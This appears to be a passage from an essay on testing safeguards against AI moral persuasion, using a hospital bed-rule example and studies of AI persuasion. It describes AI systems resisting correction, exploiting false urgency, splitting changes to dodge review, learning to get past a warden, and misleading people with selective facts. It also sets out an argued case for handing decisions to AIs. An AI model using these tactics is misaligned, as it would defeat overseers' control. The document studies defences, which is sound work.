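The first argument is historical. Almost every past society oppressed people for their sex, race or religion, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible believed they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice, yet they still kept slaves and crucified people. Ours is very unlikely to be the first generation without such a moral blind spot.

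The second argument is about probability. Suppose you are 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as how we treat prisoners, animals or the very poor, is not catastrophically wrong. If the 15 judgments are independent, the chance that all are correct is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so you should think it more likely than not that at least one of the practices is catastrophically wrong.

The result depends heavily on whether the 15 judgments are independent. The chance of a catastrophe would be only 5% if the judgments were either all right or all wrong, and 75% if at most one of the possible catastrophes could be real. Williams thinks the true figure is higher than in the example, partly because many possible errors are opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. Both arguments also assume that a whole society can be wrong by some standard other than its own, which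 some philosophers deny.

Even if Williams is right, the panel has learned little about the bed rule in particular, because each practice in the example still has only a 5% chance of being catastrophic. If an AI argued "you are probably wrong about something, so you should accept this change", the premise would be reasonable, but the conclusion would not follow from it.

But Williams undermines the idea that keeping the old rule is always safe. When errors are possible in both directions, every option carries some moral risk. Williams therefore recommends faster intellectual progress and institutions that can change quickly once people discover a mistake. In 1861 the US Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, though the states never ratified it. A safeguard that made the bed rule almost impossible to change would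 repeat that error on a small scale.

### Should the AI decide instead?

If people are this likely to be wrong, a better moral reasoner might do more good by making decisions than by advising on them. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post for Forethought's newsletter, argues that we should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because future systems could be more virtuous than people, reason better, and act quickly enough to keep up with rapid technological change. It also argues that these AIs should keep revising their values as they reflect, because an AI that permanently enforced today's values would preserve the mistakes in them.

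Bentham's Bulldog rejects a human veto because letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve his play. Letting the AI only advise isn't enough either, because people readily correct the errors they don't mind correcting. The errors that remain are the ones they most want to keep, so they would tend to ignore the AI's most valuable advice. This argument is a problem for the hospitals, because a panel that wrote the bed rule may well resist the memo hardest if the rule is badly wrong.

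The chess comparison leaves out that we know Carlsen is good because he wins games, and anyone can check the results. Moral reasoning has no such record. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI does philosophy better than the best humans, but a system that was merely very persuasive might pass that test.

While nobody can verify an AI's values, human control also limits how far a mistake can spread. A panel that adopts a bad rule can reverse it the next year. A more capable system with slightly wrong values might give the same bad rule to every hospital that used it, and then resist correction. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have also kept harmful institutions going for centuries, so human control carries its own risk of permanent error. That is true, but people have had some success removing other people from power, and they have no experience removing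 a system that can out-argue and outplan them.

In practice, the two positions are closer than they first appear. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that an AI has no hidden aims, a record of good decisions when less is at stake, and a period in which people make the decisions with its advice. Ideally, an early handover would also be reversible, through a legal process for taking power back. Today's hospitals could accept all of that and keep their safeguards. The disagreement is about when the safeguards start to do more harm than good, which depends on how often the AI is right and how bad each kind of mistake is.

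### When does a safeguard pay?

A safeguard is worth having if

(1 − p) × W × H > p × C × G + D.

Here p is the chance that an argument is sound. W is the fall in the wrongful acceptance rate, and C is the fall in the correct acceptance rate. H is the harm of acting on an unsound argument, G is the good lost by rejecting a sound one, and D is the loss caused by delay. H, G and D are in the same units, such as lives.

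The warden experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues supplies figures for W (35.0 percentage points) and C (8.6 points). If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and the warden causes no delay, it pays as long as

p < 35.0 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 0.80.

The warden is therefore worth having unless more than about 80% of the system's arguments are sound. In the unadjusted results of the simulated conversations, the falls were 22.3 and 14.8 points, which lowers that limit to 60%. Unequal stakes change the limit much more.

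| What is at stake | Limit on sound arguments, experiment with people | Limit, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong change does 10 times as much harm as a right one does good | 98% | 94% |
| A wrong change does 3 times as much harm | 92% | 82% |
| Equal stakes | 80% | 60% |
| A right change does 3 times as much good as a wrong one does harm | 58% | 33% |
| A right change does 10 times as much good | 29% | 13% |

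None of these percentages should guide a real panel. The experiment's tasks had known right answers, and helping someone choose a sensible investment differs from persuading them to give up a moral rule. The researchers report no significance test for the 8.6-point drop in correct acceptance, which came from an exploratory comparison. A warden that mistakes moral argument for manipulation could cause a larger drop. If the drop were 20 points, the limit with equal stakes would fall from 80% to 64%.

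The calculation is more useful for showing what people disagree about. Suppose an AI became so good that 90 of every 100 arguments it made were sound. The warden would then stop 3.5 wrong changes and block 7.7 right ones, so with equal stakes the hospitals should switch the warden off. This is the Carlsen case. But the warden would still be worth keeping if a wrong change did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right one did good, as it might if the hospitals couldn't reverse it. The hospitals also can't assume that p is 90% just because the system answers 90% of medical questions correctly. It might be much less reliable when it argues for taking a protection away from patients.

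Medicine has a similar dispute over how strict drug trials should be. The usual statistical threshold allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. For pancreatic cancer, an analysis cited in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (Pearce, 2026) weighed the harm from both kinds of mistake and put the best threshold between 23.9% and 27.8%, because dying patients lose much more by missing a drug that works than by trying one that doesn't. Pearce wants such patients to be able to choose the risk for themselves. It is harder to justify changing the bed rule on those grounds, because the patient who loses a bed takes a risk for somebody else's benefit.

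Delay can also make a safeguard do more harm than good. Suppose a right change to the rule would save 12 lives over the coming year, a wrong one would cause 12 deaths, and the hospitals will review the rule after that year anyway. If half of the system's arguments are sound, a safeguard with the warden's effects prevents 2.1 deaths on average and causes about 0.5, a net saving of 1.6 lives. Each month of delay loses up to half a life on average, because half the time it postpones a right change. The safeguard therefore does more harm than good if it takes much more than three months. This slightly overstates the harm of waiting, since a delay also postpones the harm from any wrong change that gets through.

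### What has caution cost in medicine?

The most striking estimate of what a safeguard costs concerns ISIS-2, a trial in the 1980s that tested drugs against blood clots in people who had had heart attacks. Hospitals in the United States recruited patients much more slowly than British ones. The researchers Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider attributed this to stricter American rules on informed consent. According to Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, they calculated the cost of the delay as

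19,633 patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake.

Their estimate was 6,538 lives (the rounded figures here give about 6,600). City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* reports estimates from 3,600 to 10,000.

Hunter objects that doctors owed their patients a proper explanation whether or not a regulation required one, so at least some of the delay came from a moral duty and not from the review system. By the same reasoning, if the hospitals would owe families an explanation of a new bed rule anyway, the time this takes shouldn't count against the safeguards. Hunter also objects that ISIS-2 was unusually successful. Delaying a trial causes no deaths if the drug turns out not to work, and neither does delaying action on an unsound moral argument.

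Hunter's other main objection is less convincing. Hunter argues that researchers waiting for approval work on other projects, so the total amount of research hardly falls and it saves roughly as many lives. But even if researchers complete as many projects, each result reaches patients later. Similarly, the bed panel's members can do other work during a two-week wait, but that doesn't help the patients who need a bed in those two weeks and can't come back later.

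A full comparison would include the deaths that review prevents, which nobody has measured. The blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed Whitney's later book on the subject and summarized its case as a single-digit number of deaths prevented per decade, against tens of thousands caused. The smaller number can't be much more than a guess, and the larger one has the problems Hunter describes. We can't conclude from these figures that review does more harm than good, but we also can't assume that it is harmless.

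Pearce gives one reason institutions may be too cautious. If a committee approves a dangerous trial, the victims are visible, but if it holds back a good treatment, the people who die without it seem to have died of their disease. The bed panel faces the same imbalance. When a patient dies after losing a bed, the family will ask who decided that, but when someone dies waiting for one, the death will be attributed to pneumonia. The hospitals could correct for this by telling the panel every month how many patients died waiting for a bed and how many recovered in one after their doctors had expected them to die. Someone other than the AI should count both.

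### Is the panel just attached to the rule it has?

Apparent caution can also be habit. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One of their examples is a survey that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers had reliable service and others had frequent cuts. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and only 5.8% chose the reliable service. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but Bostrom and Ord point to many studies with similar results.

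Their test for this bias applies to anything that can vary by degrees. If you think moving it in one direction would make things worse, the test is whether you think moving it in the opposite direction would too. If you do, you are claiming that the present level happens to be about the best one, and you should be able to explain why.

The bed rule requires one doctor's agreement, and the memo would require none. The panel can ask whether requiring two would be better. If the members don't want that either, they need to explain why one is the right number. They may have a good reason, since the patient's own doctor is the person most likely to notice that a prediction of death is wrong, and finding a second doctor at night takes time. But if their only reason is that the hospitals have always done it this way, they have reason to distrust their resistance to the memo.

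Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes answer the challenge without claiming the present level is ideal. The change may do more harm than good, or the possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. A second version of the test accounts for such harms. Suppose a ward closes for a year, more patients die waiting, and the hospitals relax the bed rule to make up for it. If the panel would rather keep the relaxed rule when the ward reopens, it has a good reason to relax the rule now.

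The test covers only consequences, and Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some acts are wrong whatever their results. A member who believes that taking a bed from a patient is wrong in that way can be right to vote no even if they can't explain why one doctor is the ideal number. The test also puts the burden of proof on whoever defends the present rule, which gives an advantage to a system that argues better than the members do. It would be safer for the members to work through the test among themselves than to let the system use it against them. The test also can't detect a bias towards novelty, which some people have.

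### How can the hospitals make caution cheaper?

A trial reduces the harm of a wrong decision. If the group has four hospitals, one could try the new rule for three months. In the earlier example, a wrong change causes 12 extra deaths a year across the group, and this trial would reduce that to an average of 0.75. But a trial this small is nearly useless for measuring whether the rule saves lives, because a difference of less than one death would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in intensive care deaths. The hospital can return to the old rule afterward, but that doesn't help a patient who died because the new rule denied them a bed.

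For the bed rule, a trial on paper would be better. For three months, all four hospitals could keep the old rule, record every case in which the new one would have moved a patient, and count how many of those patients recovered. Nobody would lose a bed, and the panel would learn how often the predictions behind the memo are wrong. It wouldn't learn how many of the people waiting would have lived if given those beds, or whether saving them would justify the transfers.

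If the hospitals try the real rule, the trial should end automatically on a set date. Williams recommends laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to keep them. Without an end date, the new rule would become the status quo and gain whatever unearned advantage the old one had.

Deadlines can reduce delay without removing any check. Hunter reports that applications to ethics committees in the Australian state of New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, 45 at the committee and 32 with the researchers. A deadline that applied only to the committee would leave much of that delay untouched. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, cites a study of a "Real-Time IRB" that cut an institutional review board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. A fall that large is hard to explain if review took almost no time,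 though one of Pearce's critics denies that there is any evidence of review delaying trials. We can't tell from the turnaround times whether the faster board made equally good decisions.

The rule for missed deadlines matters as much as the length of the deadline. A system could get its proposals through by sending reviewers more than they could read if silence counted as approval, while treating silence as refusal would let busy reviewers block a good change without giving a reason. The old rule should stay in force while the case passes to a named substitute, who has to decide within a few days.

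Small decisions need less protection, because when a mistake can do little harm, even a short delay may do more harm than the safeguard prevents. The panel could therefore let a change to the format of a bed report go through after one member has read it. This would also build the record on low-stakes decisions that Bentham's Bulldog wants to see before anyone trusts an AI with larger ones, though success with report formats is weak evidence of skill in ethics. But a system could avoid the full procedure by dividing one large change into ten small ones, so somebody outside the panel should decide which procedure applies and count all changes to the same protection together.

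### Who decides what is urgent?

Oregon's assisted-dying law has a limited exemption for urgent cases. A terminally ill patient who wants a lethal prescription must ask a doctor twice, at least 15 days apart, and must also wait 48 hours between the written request and the prescription. Some patients would die before the wait was over. Since January 2020, patients have been exempt from any waiting period longer than they are likely to live, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For this exemption, the doctor must add to the patient's record a medically confirmed certificate that death is imminent.

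The exemption removes only the wait. A second doctor must still confirm the diagnosis, and both doctors must judge that the patient is capable of deciding. The exemption also depends on a doctor's prediction of when the patient will die, not on how strongly anyone argues for haste. That prediction can be wrong, but under Oregon's law a mistake only shortens the wait of a person who has asked to die and may still change their mind.

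An urgent route for the bed rule would be more dangerous, because the system could use it to escape the other safeguards. False urgency is one of the tactics that Wachowiak and colleagues told their warden to look for. In intensive care, the system could even plead urgency truthfully, by telling the panel on any night of the year that someone may die before morning because of the old rule.

That is a reason to make the ordinary procedure fast, but not to skip it, because the same argument would apply every night and the hospitals would never use the procedure again. A case should count as urgent only if something has changed that makes waiting much more harmful than usual. If an epidemic fills every bed in the region within a week, the hospitals can confirm this from their own admissions without asking the system.

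Two people who have had no contact with the system about the proposal could check the figures and shorten the wait to a day or two. The panel should still hear the case against the change, and the outside committee should still have to approve it. Any change made this way should end when admissions return to normal, or after a month if nobody has renewed it. The hospitals should also record every decision the system flags as urgent and whether it really was, so that the people checking the next one know if, for example, nine of the last ten could have waited.

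## How could a safeguard against AI moral persuasion be tested?

The hospitals can't weigh a safeguard's benefits against its drawbacks until someone has tested it. A test could measure whether members of the bed panel change their minds less often with the safeguard in place, but the result would be hard to interpret because moral questions have no agreed answers to check against. A drop could mean that the members resisted bad arguments or that they ignored good ones.

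In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that tried to change their views. Some first read a short warning that such systems can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48.1%. Orchinik and Rand note that most of the topics have reasonable arguments on both sides, and leave open whether warnings make people more discerning or just more sceptical.

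Tests of games that teach people to spot false news show how misleading such a result can be. In an influential test of one such game, players rated 18 false posts and only three true ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 24 false posts and eight true ones. The game lowered belief in the false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in the true posts by 0.51, and players got no better at telling them apart. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a later preregistered study with Indian headlines, also found no significant improvement.

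Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend showing people both true and false items and measuring whether the intervention widens the gap between their responses to the two. Testing a safeguard against moral persuasion this way requires a substitute for "true" and "false".

### Tasks with a right answer

One substitute is a task outside ethics. In August 2026 three economists at the University of Bayreuth published an experiment on investment advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people decide how much experimental money to invest in each of six periods, then choose between two funds that tracked the same index. The first fund took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, and the second took 6 units and 3%. Someone who invests *x* units each time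 does better with the first fund if

0.91 × (*x* − 2) > 0.97 × (*x* − 6),

which is true when *x* is below about 66.7. The index's rises and falls affect both funds equally, so one fund is better whatever the market does and however cautious the investor is.

A chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, promoted one of the funds, chosen at random. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. This rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. The table restates these results as acceptance rates.

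| Advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the worse fund when the adviser promoted it | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 65.6% | 21.6 |
| Chatbot, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 64.8% | 25.2 |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 51.2% | 28.9 |
| None (share choosing each fund) | 63.7% | 36.3% | 27.4 |

The chatbot was very persuasive whichever fund it promoted, but it didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. People who did well without it were vulnerable too. Among those who had invested enough for the second fund to be better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted the other fund.

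The experiment also tested a safeguard by telling some investors that their bank provided the chatbot and might earn money from their choice. This made no significant difference to either acceptance rate.

A safeguard could pass a test like this and still fail against moral arguments. A calculator would have protected these investors almost completely, but the bed panel can't use one to decide how much arrival time should matter.

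### Arguments with planted flaws

Researchers can test a case more like the bed memo by writing two versions of one moral argument and planting a flaw in one of them. Suppose the new rule would rely on predictions that doctors make a week before they expect a patient to die. The sound version of the memo gives the error rate for those predictions. The flawed version gives the much lower error rate for predictions made on the last day, without mentioning the difference. Even someone who doesn't know whether the new rule is right can see that the flawed version gives less reason to adopt it.

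Some of the flaws should be errors in moral reasoning, such as using "fair" in two different senses or counting the same benefit twice. A good safeguard would reduce acceptance of the flawed versions more than of the sound ones. The 2012 experiment on delay similarly compared a strong argument with a weak one.

However, researchers can plant only flaws they understand, and a more capable AI may make mistakes that nobody recognises, even in the "sound" version of an argument. A flawed argument can also have a correct conclusion, so researchers should ask people both how they would vote and whether the argument supports the change.

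### The same AI on opposite sides

In another test, an AI argues for a change with a randomly chosen half of the participants and against it with the other half, much as Lyu and colleagues' two models argued for opposing moral theories. Any difference between the groups afterwards, beyond chance, comes from the side the AI took. A good safeguard should shrink that difference, which can be measured without anyone deciding which argument is better.

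*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used this design with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it, so the AI's assigned side made a difference of about 25 points. In a later experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. Belief then rose by 4.6 points or fell by 11.0, which reduced the difference to about 16 points.

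This was an improvement because about 91% of the theories were false and the instruction mainly weakened the case for the false ones. With a moral question, researchers would see the difference shrink but couldn't tell whether the better or the worse side had lost influence. A panel that ignored every argument would get a perfect result, since it would end up with the same views whichever side the AI took. Researchers therefore need to combine this test with planted flaws, which show whether people still respond to good arguments.

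### Later reflection and outside ethicists

Researchers could also compare a person's verdict with one the same person reaches under better conditions several months later, after reading the best case on each side and discussing the question with others. A safeguard would do well if it brought the first verdict closer to the later one. But lasting judgments aren't necessarily right. Lyu and colleagues' participants mostly kept their shifts for two weeks, whichever theory they had heard, and people can also hold a view for a long time because they are stubborn.

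A test could also compare overseers' judgments with those of ethicists who have never dealt with the AI, since it can't have influenced them. But ethicists often disagree, and using only the cases on which they agree would leave out the hardest ones. They may also share their society's blind spots. If the AI had discovered a moral mistake that most ethicists still make, overseers who rightly listened to it would score worse.

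### One full experiment

Suppose the hospitals want to test an AI critic that responds to the system's arguments. They divide people into four groups, which hear either sound or flawed arguments, with or without the critic. For half of each group, the system argues for weakening a patient protection, and for the other half, it argues for strengthening one.

1. Participants rate the current rule from 0 to 100 and give a reason. They also judge some related cases that the system won't discuss.
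2. They talk with the system for a set time. The critic takes part in two of the four groups.
3. They vote on the change, rate the rule again and make a choice with real consequences.
4. Two weeks and three months later, they repeat the ratings and the related cases.

For the consequential choice in their first study, Orchinik and Rand asked people which of two housing organisations with different aims should receive $100. In a test of the safeguard, the choice could be between a charity that treats patients in order of arrival and one that treats those most likely to recover.

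Asking people what they think of the AI wouldn't be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that detailed labels changed how people saw an AI that told them what they wanted to hear, but did not make them less susceptible to its advice. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

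The researchers should preregister the list of flaws, the rules for excluding participants and the main outcome, so that they can't later pick whichever result favours the critic. The main outcome would be

(S₁ − F₁) − (S₀ − F₀),

where S and F are the shares of people who accept sound and flawed arguments, with the critic (1) and without it (0). This treats accepting a flawed argument and rejecting a sound one as equally bad. Guay and colleagues advise researchers who want different weights to set them before the experiment. It should also use many pairs of arguments, because a result from one pair might depend on its subject.

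### How many people would it take?

Suppose that without the critic people accept 65% of both sound and flawed arguments, and that with it they still accept 65% of the sound ones but only 55% of the flawed ones. An experiment with flawed arguments alone would compare 65% with 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 372

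people, or about 740 in total. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

That cheaper experiment can't distinguish a good critic from one that makes people stubborn. The full experiment has to detect a 10-point difference between two gaps, and chance affects the results of all four groups:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3 × 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 729.

This comes to about 2,900 people, roughly four times as many. If 21% dropped out before the follow-up, as in Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,700.

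In the Bayreuth experiment, disclosing the bank's interest widened the gap between good and bad advice by 3.6 points. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 9 points, so the researchers couldn't rule out a 10-point improvement, even with 1,200 investors across the four groups.

Safeguards for whole panels, such as a Delphi procedure, are much harder to test. Five people who deliberate together produce one decision, so 2,900 decisions would take about 14,600 people. Each panel could judge several arguments to reduce this number, but the earlier arguments might affect how the members judge the later ones.

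### An AI that adapts to the safeguard

A test against an AI that never changes its approach can make a safeguard look much better than it is. Suppose an AI has ten ways of misleading people, each of which works 60% of the time, and the safeguard completely blocks eight of them. An AI that uses all ten equally often will succeed 12% of the time, so the safeguard seems to have removed four-fifths of the danger. But an AI that has learned which two still work will succeed 60% of the time, the same as with no safeguard.

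This can happen even if nobody wants to defeat the warden, because training a system on the replies that overseers accept favours whatever gets past the warden. In an experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, but it could still make a conspiracy theory more believable by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. A safeguard that checked only individual facts would miss this.

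A better test would let the AI practise against the safeguard and then measure how often it persuades people who weren't involved in the practice. The researchers should report this rate after different amounts of practice. If the rate is still rising when the practice ends, the last figure is only a minimum for what a system with more practice could achieve.

The AI could practise on simulated people, such as the persuasion target in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), so that fewer volunteers would be exposed to it. But the final test would still need human volunteers. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of training people to resist AI persuasion, suggests that tests between AIs may overestimate how easily people are persuaded.

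The final test should also include several systems. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, three raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. Testing a safeguard only against GPT-5.2 would have exposed people to little harmful persuasion, and so would have shown little about whether the safeguard works.

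Some alignment researchers want to go further and have AIs search for new ways of misleading people, so that defences can be built against those methods. One AI would try to convince people of both true and false claims. Other AIs would look for methods that work better for false claims than for true ones, describe those methods in terms people can check, and learn to detect them. Repeating this with each new generation of AI might show overseers what to expect before they meet it at work. It might also show that people can no longer oversee such systems effectively.

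The main hazard is that research meant to protect people from AI persuasion would create new ways to mislead them. Fraudsters and authoritarian governments could use a newly discovered method long before most people had any protection from it, and other AIs could learn it from the published results. Someone could steal the system trained to mislead people, or the system could influence the researchers. Critics compare the research to making viruses more dangerous to study them.

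Researchers could lower the risk by using trivial questions, keeping the system isolated and publishing how well the defences work without describing the methods. They should also agree beforehand on what finding would make them stop. But the search works best where people know which claims are false, so its results may not carry over to moral arguments.

### Volunteers are not overseers

Most of these experiments use paid volunteers who talk to the AI once, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than overseers who work with one system for months. Costello and colleagues found that people changed their views more if they trusted AI more, and less if they used it often. An overseer may well do both, so this finding doesn't show which group is easier to persuade.

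Long use could also change how well a safeguard works. Panel members might learn to ignore a critic's warnings, or rely on the critic so much that their unaided judgment gets worse, as people's did in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. Researchers should therefore test overseers with and without the critic after several months of use.

The hospitals could occasionally add test memos to the panel's ordinary work, much as GAO sent review boards an invented medical device. The members would agree to the testing in advance without knowing which memos were tests, and someone outside the panel would make sure no test decision affected a patient. Half the test memos should be sound, because a panel that expected every test to be a trick would learn to reject everything.

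One panel would give only rough results. If it accepted 13 of 20 flawed memos in a year, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points. Several hospital groups could pool their results, and a large experiment with volunteers could first rule out safeguards that fail even in a single session.

### Is it acceptable to change people's morals for research?

An experiment on moral persuasion may leave participants with changed values. Teng and colleagues' participants didn't know that the chatbot was trying to change their moral judgments, and the shifts seemed to last at least two weeks. The university's ethics committee approved the study, but the paper doesn't mention a debriefing, in which researchers explain afterwards what they did and why.

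Other researchers have told participants more. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the consent form disclosed that some of the information might be inaccurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the AI's instructions stated that participants had accepted that it might lie and would learn the correct answer afterwards. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of AI assistants with hidden incentives, the consent form told people that the researchers were withholding some details, and a full debriefing followed. All three teams treated their participants better than the Zurich researchers treated Reddit's users, who never had the chance to refuse.

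For a test of moral persuasion, the form should also state that an AI may try to change the participant's moral views. Such a form is itself a warning, and Orchinik and Rand's warning halved the effect of persuasion. The comparison between groups would still be fair, since every group would read the same form. The test would also be more realistic, because overseers already know that the system may be trying to persuade them.

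Debriefing participants on the first day might undo the effect the researchers want to measure at follow-up, but waiting three months could leave people making real decisions based on an argument with a planted flaw. One compromise is to debrief everyone after the two-week follow-up, then check at three months whether any influence remains. The researchers should also check the related cases, because an argument about hospital beds might have changed someone's view of assisted dying.

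Debriefing can work well when the facts are known. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory. Participants then read that it had probably misled them, and had a second AI conversation that corrected the false claims from the first. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment.

Ending up more sceptical of a conspiracy theory is usually a good result. But if a debriefing pushed people past their original moral view, the researchers would have changed those people's values a second time. Even returning them exactly to that view would assume it was right. The debriefing should show participants their first rating and the reason they gave for it, reveal what the AI was told to do, point out any planted flaw and present the best case for the other side. A person, not another persuasive AI, should answer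 questions, and participants should then decide for themselves what to believe.
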